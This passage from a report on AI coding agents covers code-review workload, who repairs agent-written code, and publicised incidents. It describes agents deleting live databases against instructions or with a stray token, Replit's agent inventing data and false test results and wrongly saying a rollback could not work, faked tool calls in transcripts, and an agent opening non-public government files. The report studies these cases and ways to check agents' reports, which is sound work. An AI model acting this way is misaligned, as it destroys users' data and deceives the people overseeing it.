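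Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers reviewed more pull requests than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

Approving without comment resembles the ritual review that Romanchuk and Bondar predicted, although a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong does the same. But careful reading becomes less likely as the amount of code grows. If the number of pull requests doubles and each is 20% longer, a reviewer has 2.4 times as many lines to read, and would need 12 hours a week instead of five to read them at the same pace.

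The company set no usage limits on its AI tools and encouraged experimentation, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The gains were concentrated in newer repositories and barely appeared in the oldest code.

### What a flat revert rate shows

He and colleagues found that the company's rates of reverts (changes undone after the merge) and later fixes both stayed flat while output grew. This is evidence against the fear that AI-written code and thinner human review would quickly fill the product with faults. The evidence is stronger because the pull requests had also grown, and larger changes have more room for errors.

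But even at a flat rate, more output means more failures for somebody to explain. Nobody can revert or fix a fault until someone notices it, so the retailer's merge script would have counted as a success for about half a year. At the company in the study, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written climbed to about 90%, rising fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Much of that code was therefore less than six months old when the data ended, so the data would mostly miss faults that take as long to appear as the blank keys did.

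Flat rates also don't show why quality stayed steady. The models may have improved, the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or people may have kept reading the changes that mattered. To test whether it still needs human review, a company could let a random half of its low-risk changes skip that review, then count the faults in both halves a year later.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

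Reviewers who are short of time may rely on test results, so it matters how often a maintainer would reject code that passes. One experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects that automatically tests each proposed solution. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by agents, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

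Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their own projects made years ago. The researchers therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. The researchers divided each agent's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests.

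Some of these changes were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem, and the tests didn't catch it. An agent could have truthfully reported that every one of these changes passed all tests.

The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise after criticism. But the researchers told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". This matters more for comparing models' scores than for this experiment, because the maintainers judged the code themselves.

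### Who fixes the code after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined what happened to 6,774 pull requests from five agents after popular open-source projects merged them between December 2024 and July 2025. They compared these with 5,044 human pull requests.

The researchers looked for a later pull request that was classed as a fix, merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. Such a fix followed 22.9% of the agents' merges, but many of these fixes repaired something else. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each fix corrected a fault that the earlier change had introduced. A researcher rechecked 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed and agreed with its judgment on 54.

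By this stricter test, 4.5% of the agents' merges needed a fix within a month. For a fair comparison, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues limited agents and people to the same period, and the rates were 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The relative difference is large, but the overall rates differ by only about 13 fixes per 1,000 merges. Both rates are probably too low, because the method misses slow faults and repairs made in other files, and it would have counted the merge script as needing no fix.

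Agents also wrote most of the repairs to agents' code:

| Who wrote the merged change | Fixed by a person | Fixed by the same agent | Fixed by another agent | Confirmed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.1% | – | 10.9% | 110 |
| All five agents | 27.4% | 69.6% | 3.0% | 263 |
| GitHub Copilot | 5.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 40 |
| Devin | 23.9% | 72.7% | 3.4% | 88 |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.4% | 59.2% | 2.4% | 125 |

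On average, agents made 78.8% of the commits in each of their merged pull requests, and 87.4% in those that fixed earlier faults. But only 54.1% of all the merged pull requests contained only agents' commits, so people or other automated tools had contributed to nearly half. These figures exclude Codex, whose commits appear under the developer's own login. The true shares for the other agents could be higher, because any commit without an agent's label counted as human.

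Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own job. That is true of writing the code, but "the same agent" means only the same product. One person could have used Devin to write a change and another to repair it, with nothing carried over between sessions. The study also didn't measure whether someone had to find the fault and ask for the fix. The data show that the agent did some of the maintenance, but not who was accountable for the fault.

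Pull requests with more review activity more often needed a fix after merging. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Difficult changes probably produce both more discussion and more bugs. The length of the review made no clear difference.

### Who looks after the code later

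Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study that seems to contradict theirs. Sawada and colleagues (2026) tracked 508 randomly chosen agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of all commits to them.

One study covers repairs in the first month, while the other covers every commit to a file, including new features and routine upkeep. Agents may therefore fix most of the early faults in their code while people do most of the later work on it. The human share is uncertain because some of the 83.2% could be agents' work done under a person's login, as happens with Codex.

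If an agent writes a file and a series of people then change it, the file has many occasional contributors. Bird and colleagues (2011) found that Microsoft Windows components with more minor contributors, defined as developers who had each made less than 5% of the changes to a component, tended to have more failures. The number of minor contributors was more strongly correlated with failures than the component's size, its complexity or how much its code had changed. A likely explanation is that occasional contributors don't know the component well, and the usual advice from this research is to send changes to its owner.

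Later work weakened the finding. Foucault and colleagues (2015) confirmed that ownership and quality were correlated in open-source projects, but found that ownership measures added little information about quality once other facts about the code were taken into account. In those projects, many minor contributors may mostly indicate that a component is large and busy.

No published study appears to have tested whether the Windows result holds for agents, and the original measure would be misleading. An agent that made 90% of the commits to a component would count as its main contributor, even if it started each session with no knowledge of the component. With Codex, the commits would make the developer look like an expert on code they may barely have read. The explanation for the Windows result probably still applies, since both people and agents make mistakes in code they don't know. To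 test it, researchers would have to count the people who can explain a component rather than the accounts that have changed it.

Human teams can partly recover when a code author leaves. In research by Rigby et al., cited by Takerngsaksiri et al., experienced colleagues took over abandoned code, but they could do so because they had gained that experience while the author was still there. When an agent both writes and repairs the code, nobody gains that experience. The retailer's data team had no such experience when it inherited the merge script.

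Developers may also care less about agent-written code. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that developers feel less ownership of code as agents gain autonomy. This could affect repairs, because developers in an earlier study said they went back to clean up their own code mainly because they felt responsible for it. Someone who feels that the agent wrote the code may still accept the blame for it but be slower to look for faults.

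### What reviewers say they require

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Each answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written code. Nearly two-thirds (64.9%) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and the rest trusted them as much or more.

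| What reviewers said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour usually convince me to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| My own reasoning through the critical cases usually convinces me | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block the change if I can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| A statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change is among the most useful things to have | 16.3% | 33.9% |
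| A named maintenance owner is among the most useful things to have | 13.8% | 12.6% |

Reviewers said they used tests more often for AI-written code, even though tests were less likely to convince them. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, since it could have made the same wrong assumption in both the code and the tests. The merge script's tests never included a blank key. A reviewer who worked through the critical cases might have asked about one.

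The last two rows are the most useful for deciding who should own the code. Reviewers cared twice as much about a statement of ownership when an AI had written the change, but no more about the name of a maintainer. Rahman and colleagues infer that reviewers want somebody to accept responsibility for the particular change. A company that fills in an owner field automatically would supply a name without showing that the person had accepted responsibility.

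*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) appears to draw on the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. It reports that reviewers will spend time on an AI-written change if it is limited in scope, someone has checked it beyond the automated tests, and a person will answer questions and look after it later. Otherwise, the submitter saves time and the reviewer has to supply the explanation and the checks. Many open-source projects now have rules meant to prevent this. The paper cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories; 74% of those policies required human involvement.

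These are all self-reports, and the survey may have encouraged people to describe a contrast by asking about human and AI code side by side. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed edit labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect edits when the code was more complex. The experiment used short edits rather than whole pull requests, but it suggests that reviewers may be less strict about AI-written code than they believe.

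### Whether people read what they answer for

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analyses what four experienced programmers wrote in 2025 about working with agents. All four held themselves fully accountable for the results, but they differed on what this required. Mitchell Hashimoto wrote, "I'm not shipping code I don't understand." Simon Willison took it to mean delivering code that he had proven to work. Armin Ronacher held that the person remains responsible even when an agent writes the code. Peter Steinberger kept control of the architecture and looked at key parts, but admitted, "most code I don't read."

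So at least one well-known developer accepts responsibility for code he hasn't read. The two can be compatible, since Osmani also expects people to answer for releases without reading everything in them. But not reading the code limits what a person can explain afterwards. A developer who knew only the merge script's architecture could say that it groups records by a key and deletes the duplicates, but might not know what it does when the key is blank.

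Ververs and colleagues also surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. Nearly all agreed that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. Among the 171 who regularly used agents, 86% wanted a person to make all or most of the final judgement that a change is ready to ship. Only 36% wanted a person to do all or most of the work of checking a change for gaps and risks, while another 36% would leave most or all of it to the agent and the rest would share it equally. Many developers therefore want to keep the decision but hand over much of the reading that should inform it. (The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and most of the respondents worked in Germany, so the percentages are only a rough guide.)

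According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed use AI to understand other people's pull requests or guide their review, and a quarter use it to decide which parts need their attention. This can be sensible when a reviewer is short on time and needs to focus on risky code, such as code that deletes records. But a reviewer who reads an AI's summary and then approves the change has relied on a second report that could be wrong.

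None of this evidence shows what share of developers read every line of code they are responsible for. Some clearly don't, and the workload at the company He and colleagues studied makes it doubtful that most reviewers there could. Counting approvals won't answer the question, and neither will surveying developers, because few would admit to their employer that they had approved code without reading it.

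Logs from the review page would help a little in showing what reviewers read. If a reviewer never opened 30 of the 50 changed files there and never downloaded the change to read elsewhere, they almost certainly didn't read it all. But a reviewer who opened every file may have scrolled through without taking it in. Eye-tracking would show where reviewers looked, but it requires a laboratory, where people know they are being watched.

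A company could learn more by testing what people understand. It could pick 100 recent changes at random, choose one passage from each, and ask whoever accepted responsibility for the change to explain what the passage does and what input would break it. It should ask within a day or two, before people forget, and tell them in advance that their answers won't affect their pay. If they could answer correctly about 95 of the passages, the company would have good reason to trust its reviews. If they could do so for only 40, they would still be responsible for all 100 changes, but the company would need another way to catch errors. For the merge script, the company would have asked what happens to two records with blank keys.

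## Incidents and how the companies assigned blame

A company may not learn how little its reviewers understood until something breaks and customers or journalists ask why. Most companies investigate in private, but a few failures involving agents have led to public explanations. People have blamed an employee, a permission, a missing check or the agent itself, and what they blame affects what the company fixes.

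### Amazon's cloud disruption in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the 13-hour disruption. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

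Amazon disputed the cause in a statement on 20 February. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

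The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the cause. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the permissions explain why it was able to, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but Amazon gave no reason to think an engineer would have.

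If Kiro asks for permission by default, somebody either approved the deletion or had let the agent work without asking. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, repeats the claim that engineers let Kiro act without human intervention, which fits the second possibility. If so, the mistake was a decision about how much the agent could do alone, and a manager may have shared in that decision.

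The sides also disagree about whether this had happened before. Employees told the Financial Times that it was at least the second recent disruption involving an AI tool, and three of them said the earlier one involved Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company disputes where it happened, not that it happened. (Many news sites repeated the original story, but they relied on the same anonymous sources, so the number of articles adds little.)

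Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Peer review makes sense whichever account is right, since a second person might have stopped the deletion. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers probably shouldn't have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". Amazon didn't mention any change to Kiro itself in its statement.

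### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Three weeks later, Amazon was defending its AI tools again. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that its shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. In the best-known, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two incidents at Amazon. On 2 March, the site showed wrong delivery times, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process. If these second-hand figures are right, the 2 March incident accounts for less than 2% of the orders lost in the two.

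Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, discussed the outages at a weekly meeting on 10 March. An internal document prepared for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" going back to the third quarter of 2025 and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Roytburg credits the discovery of the deletion to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits it to CNBC. The reference may have been deleted to hide an embarrassing cause, or because someone checked the incidents and found that the draft was wrong.

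On 11 March, Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI". It blamed a user error and its own systems, which allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have.

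The internal document and Amazon's rebuttal could both be accurate. The rebuttal covered about a week of incidents, while the document described a trend over several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader term than "AI-written code", since it includes changes that an engineer types by hand after asking an assistant what to do.

Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to accept. If a colleague had given the engineer the same bad advice, an ordinary investigation would have listed the advice as a cause, along with the old wiki page and the decision to trust it. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, which suggests it took the advice more seriously than "unrelated" implies.

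### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times also reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described the rule as already in force. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement, and Amazon repeated the denial in its rebuttal.

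Business Insider reported that Amazon did introduce other approvals. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers would need to have two people review each change and record it in an approval tool. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The reported rule covers all code changes to those systems, with or without AI, so Amazon could truthfully deny adding a requirement specifically for engineers who use AI, even though those engineers now needed more approvals.

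Basing the rule on the system being changed is probably better than basing it on the tool used. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers disclosing that they used AI, and it would not have covered the 5 March change if no AI was involved. It could also overload senior engineers. A senior engineer who had to sign off for five colleagues, each making six changes a day, would have 16 minutes per change in an eight-hour day and no time for other work. If the rule requires two reviewers, each may assume that the other has read the code carefully.

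The company had also been pushing its developers to use AI, aiming for 80% to code with it every week. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for software engineers that puts the outcome above the choice of tools. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes the guideline as emphasising results for customers over how much AI engineers use. It is unclear whether the outages influenced this change.

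Amazon's critics think it protected its products at its employees' expense. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), a partly satirical column, says that AWS usually explains an outage in a terse notice, but that Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks once reporters mentioned AI. Quinn accuses the company of laying off staff, pushing the rest to use AI, and then blaming them for supervising it badly. That would put those employees in a moral crumple zone. However, Amazon blamed its own systems as well as its users, and it didn't deny responsibility for the outages the way Air Canada tried to for its chatbot's answer in *Moffatt*.

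### PocketOS and a credential with too much power

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

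According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.

Crane put most of the blame on the vendors. He argued that Cursor's advertised safeguards had failed, and that Railway should have required confirmation before letting such a token delete a volume and should have stored the backups separately from the data. He also pointed out that he had been using one of the best models on sale, so nobody could blame the failure on a cheap one.

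Railway recovered the data within days. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an old deletion route that lacked the delay Railway applied elsewhere. The company then added the delay to that route. This supports part of Crane's case, because Railway could protect all its customers with one change that none of them could make themselves.

His case is weaker on the things PocketOS controlled. It had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. PocketOS probably could not recover its losses under Cursor's terms, since even the business agreement excludes liability for lost data and makes the customer responsible for backups.

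Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, blamed himself for a similar accident. While he was using Claude Code to update a website, the agent destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. Nolan reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation with wrong information about what was safe to delete. AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish.

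Crane and Grigorev both lost a live database to an agent and got it back, yet they assigned blame in nearly opposite ways. This is partly because Grigorev had knowingly let the agent work on the live system, while Crane thought his was confined to staging. But Crane, a founder with angry customers, also had more reason to look for an outside cause than Grigorev, an engineer writing about his own website.

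### Replit's agent and its false reports

The best-known case in which an agent also misreported its work happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, after he had told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit's product let the agent work directly on the live database, so it didn't need a misplaced token.

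Lemkin also said the agent had used invented data and false test results to hide faults. After the deletion, it told him a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one and it worked.

That last statement is an exception to the pattern in the controlled tests, where agents' admissions of failure were more reliable than their claims of success. The agent had deleted the data, as it said, but it was wrong that the data was permanently lost. A user who believed the agent might have given up on records that could be restored in a few clicks.

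Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said the deletion should never have been possible. Replit started separating development databases from live ones automatically. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code, and offered Lemkin a refund.

Separating the databases protects against deletion much better than a firmer instruction would. Lemkin had already told the agent not to change anything, and it deleted the live database anyway. An agent without access to that database can't delete it, however badly it follows instructions. Separation would not have prevented the false test results, though, because an agent can invent those without access to the live database.

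### OpenAI and Services Australia

In a case that ran from June to October 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare and welfare payments. OpenAI told the Australian government weeks after learning of this. In the other cases, a vendor could blame a customer or an employee for setting up the agent badly. OpenAI had no customer to blame because it had built the agent and was running it itself.

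A company in this position could argue that the files were poorly protected. Poor protection might explain how the agent reached the files, but not why it opened them, and the company would still have to explain what limits it had set for its own agent.

The delay in reporting the incident is a separate problem from the AI agent's access, and better access controls won't fix it. A government can't hold a company to account, in Bovens's sense, for an incident it doesn't know about. The agency may also start changing passwords and checking which files the AI agent opened weeks later than it could have. The company needs a deadline for telling the people affected, and someone with the authority to send the notice before the investigation is finished.

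### What each explanation leads a company to fix

| What the explanation names | Example | Likely repair | What it can leave unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | An Amazon engineer followed bad advice | Training or discipline | The next person can make the same mistake |
| A permission | The PocketOS token could delete a volume | Narrower access | Harm the agent can do within its proper access |
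| A process or safeguard | Railway's old deletion route had no delay | Reviews, delays and backups | Approvals by people who haven't read the change |
| The model | Replit's agent ignored the code freeze | Better training or another model | Excessive access and missing checks |

Those who ran the agents or the affected platforms gave five explanations, two from Amazon and one each from Replit, Railway and Grigorev. They blamed a person in three, excessive access in two, and a missing check or safeguard in three, with most explanations giving two of these causes. None of them treated the model as the main cause, although Lemkin and Crane both severely criticised their agents.

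Companies that sell agents have an obvious reason to prefer the first three explanations, but those explanations are also the most useful to whoever has to fix the problem. A company that uses an agent can narrow a token's permissions in an afternoon, but it may wait months for a better model and still not know whether the fault is gone. The narrower token also limits the damage from mistakes by later models.

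Blaming "user error" can end an investigation too early. In Amazon's December case, somebody had configured a role with too much access, and it isn't clear from the public accounts whether that was the engineer who used Kiro. If it was an administrator, retraining the engineer would leave other people with the same access. A useful explanation would identify who configured the role, who could have noticed that its access was too broad, and why nobody did.

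The retailer would face the same choice over the merge script. It could blame the reviewer and perhaps tell everyone to read diffs more carefully, or it could blame the script's permission to delete records and set the limit on deletions discussed earlier.

### What a handful of publicised cases can't show

These cases are of almost no use for estimating how often agents cause serious damage, because nobody has published the number of agent sessions with access to live systems. The cases became public because a newspaper had sources or a user with a large audience was angry. An agent that quietly corrupted a small firm's invoices would probably attract no attention, and a slow fault like the merge script's might never be traced to an agent.

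These incidents also don't show that agents are more dangerous than other software or than people. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro disruption, AWS had a 15-hour outage that affected services including Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. That outage did far more damage than the Kiro disruption, which took down one cost-tracking tool in China, but it isn't evidence that agents are safer.

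The conditions behind these failures may be common even if disasters are rare. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey doesn't measure how often unchecked code causes harm, and SonarSource sells code-scanning tools, so it benefits from alarming results.

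The cases also don't show whether the repairs worked. If Amazon had fewer outages after its 90-day reset, the reason could be the extra reviewers, or that engineers made fewer changes while the rules were in force. To tell which, the company would have to compare failures per change, ideally with similar systems that the reset didn't cover.

### What an agent's apology is worth

The agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases produced what looked like confessions. Replit's agent wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked". The Cursor agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked. Both statements spread widely, and many readers took them as explanations of what had gone wrong.

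An agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused an incident. The agent writes it after the event, usually in reply to an angry user, from the same conversation and tool results that the user could read. The agent generally has no separate record of why it chose an action. Language models are also trained on many human apologies, so an agent can produce a fluent one whether or not the reasons in it are true.

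Research on simpler tasks gives another reason to doubt models' explanations of their own work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer was correct, and it explained that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that it had instead used two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out the last digit.

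Parts of an agent's apology can still be useful. An engineer can't check "I panicked", but if the agent names the command it ran and the token it used, the engineer can check both against the logs in minutes. The Cursor agent's list of broken rules could show that its instructions contained those rules, which would rule out the explanation that nobody had told it about them. The list doesn't show why the agent broke them.

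An investigator should therefore use the agent's confession to decide where to look, but base the findings on the logs. Yang and colleagues treated agents' admissions similarly in their study of false reports.

A company could also test how readily its agent confesses to accidents it did not cause. It could give the agent the log of an accident that a person caused, accuse the agent of causing it, and ask for an explanation. If the agent apologised and described its own poor judgement in 15 of 20 such trials, its apology after a later incident would be weak evidence that it was at fault.

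## Ways to check a completion report

A reviewer can check a completion report against the logs before the merge, just as an investigator would check an agent's confession. Checking one claim at a time is best, because one report often mixes true claims with false ones. Suppose the agent that wrote the merge script had made five claims.

| Claim | Record that could confirm it | What the record leaves open |
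|---|---|---|
| I changed these four files | The diff | Whether the changes are right, and whether the agent changed anything outside the code, such as a database setting |
| I updated every program that calls the function | A search of the whole codebase, compared with the diff | Programs in other repositories, or ones that call the function indirectly |
| All tests pass | A test log for the exact version up for merging | Inputs that no test includes, such as a blank key |
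| Duplicate customers now merge correctly | The customer table before and after a trial run on a copy | Records that arrive later in a different form |
| Nothing else is affected | No single record, though tests of other programs and a comparison of other tables help | Everything that nobody compared |

Git generates the diff, so the agent can't leave out a changed file. A search would have exposed the report's false claim about callers, but a reviewer who confirmed its claim about tests would still have learned nothing about blank keys.

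The last claim is the hardest to check, and agents do little to support it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that the tests agents write rarely cover what should stay unchanged. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments for agents' work, gives an example in which an agent reports "Issue resolved, no breaking changes", but the diff shows an outside library that the agent added without approval. *RAILS* ranks the agent's own report lowest as evidence, below the diff, the test log and a security scan.

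### Linking each claim to its evidence

The simplest method is to make the agent attach the command, output or lines of code that support each claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a tool to look for errors in code, kept only the line of output with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), and reported "All clean." That line showed that the tool had run, but not whether it had found errors, and a later check found one. If the agent had put the line next to its claim, a reader could have seen that the line didn't support it.

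Software can do some of this reading. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which every claim comes with the location of its source, and a checker fetches the source itself. The checker compares exact values mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model evaluates the claim using only the cited passage. In one example, the checker rejects a claim that the agent emailed a report because it cannot retrieve the cited source. The agent may still have sent the email, but a company is usually right to treat an unsupported claim as unproven.

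The weakness of this method is that the agent chooses what to cite. Even if the merge script's agent had linked its claim about callers to a real search, the reader would still have had to notice that the search covered only one folder.

The company should also store the logs where the agent can't edit them. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. The review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it covered.

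### Running the checks outside the agent

If the company's own servers run the tests, the agent can't invent the results. The results must also belong to the right version of the code. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, ties each approval and test result to one exact version. Once, somebody added a commit after the approval, and the workflow blocked reuse of the earlier approval and test results. Of the five pull requests that reached this version check, three went on to a test release and two stopped before the merge. This is a company's account of its own system, and five cases can't show that the system prevents failures.

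Pang and colleagues also separate kinds of evidence that people easily confuse. When a server accepts a request to deploy new code, that shows only that it received the request. After a server accepted a request before the running program had changed, MewDesign began also checking which version is running, whether it is healthy, and whether a basic task works for a user. These checks would have caught the "deployed and healthy" report that described an older version.

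A company should also make a check fail when its evidence is missing because, as Kainan and Hershman point out, GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped".

### Looking at the state of the system

A test log records what happened during a test, while a query of the customer table shows which customers are there now. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checking system based on this difference. One part of the system works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't reduce the goal to passing the tests it was given. Other parts then inspect the delivered files and run programs. The system doesn't mark a result as verified if only the agent's own record supports it.

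Sun and colleagues had the system choose the best of five attempts at each of 36 command-line tasks. Each task had both working and failed attempts. The system succeeded on 30 tasks, while a judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts succeeded on 24. The comparison probably favors the new system, because Sun and colleagues counted a success whenever a working attempt tied for first place. The system sorts attempts into a few broad grades, so it can produce many ties.

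In two of the six tasks it got wrong, the system approved a failing attempt because it had treated the state the agent left behind as the correct one. The retailer could easily make the same mistake. On the morning after the deletion, a query for customers with matching keys would have found none, because the script had reduced 3,000 blank keys to one. A better query would have compared the number of customers in the partner's file with the number that reached the table.

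Checks like these can be slow. When Sun and colleagues' system gave an agent feedback while it worked, the agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long.

### Tests the agent did not write or see

Agents sometimes write tests that a broken program would pass. In *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that handles email rules. The researchers replaced the function with one that only returned zero, and the test still passed because it checked that the result was zero.

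Tests written by agents often pass but miss faults. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) measured whether agents' tests detect deliberately broken versions of a program. The agent with the most passing tests wrote one that ran correctly in 82.8% of cases, but only 33.8% of cases had a test that caught every fault the developers' own test caught.

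*FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build features in stages and then ran hidden tests. The agent's own tests passed but the hidden ones failed in 28.7% of cases when the previous stage was correct, and in 75.5% when it was not. An agent's report that its tests pass is therefore much less reliable when the agent is building on faulty code.

For the merge script, a colleague who had not read the code could have listed test cases that the script might mishandle, such as two customers who share an email address or one who has none. The colleague should keep these cases from the agent, because Ma and colleagues found that agents with access to run tests can pass them without delivering what the user requested.

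Hidden tests can also be too narrow. One of Sun and colleagues' tasks asked for a fast program for a calculation on matrices (grids of numbers). The agent's program passed the benchmark's hidden tests, which checked the answer for only one random matrix of each size. The checking system tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the program's answer broke a condition stated in the task. That input was a two-by-two matrix with one row of enormous numbers and one of small ones.

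### A second model as reviewer

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the transcript of the preceding work. It picks out the claims that the transcript could confirm or contradict, looks for the relevant records, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and reasons. Its instructions use patterns the researchers found in disputed reports, such as evidence from a different version of the code.

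For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and transcripts and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They ran both methods on 419 reports and could score 2,356 claims from 409 of them.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of its alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims it caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
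| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so the rarer kind counts as much as the common one. Only about one claim in five was unfaithful, so a detector that never flagged a claim would classify about 80% of claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

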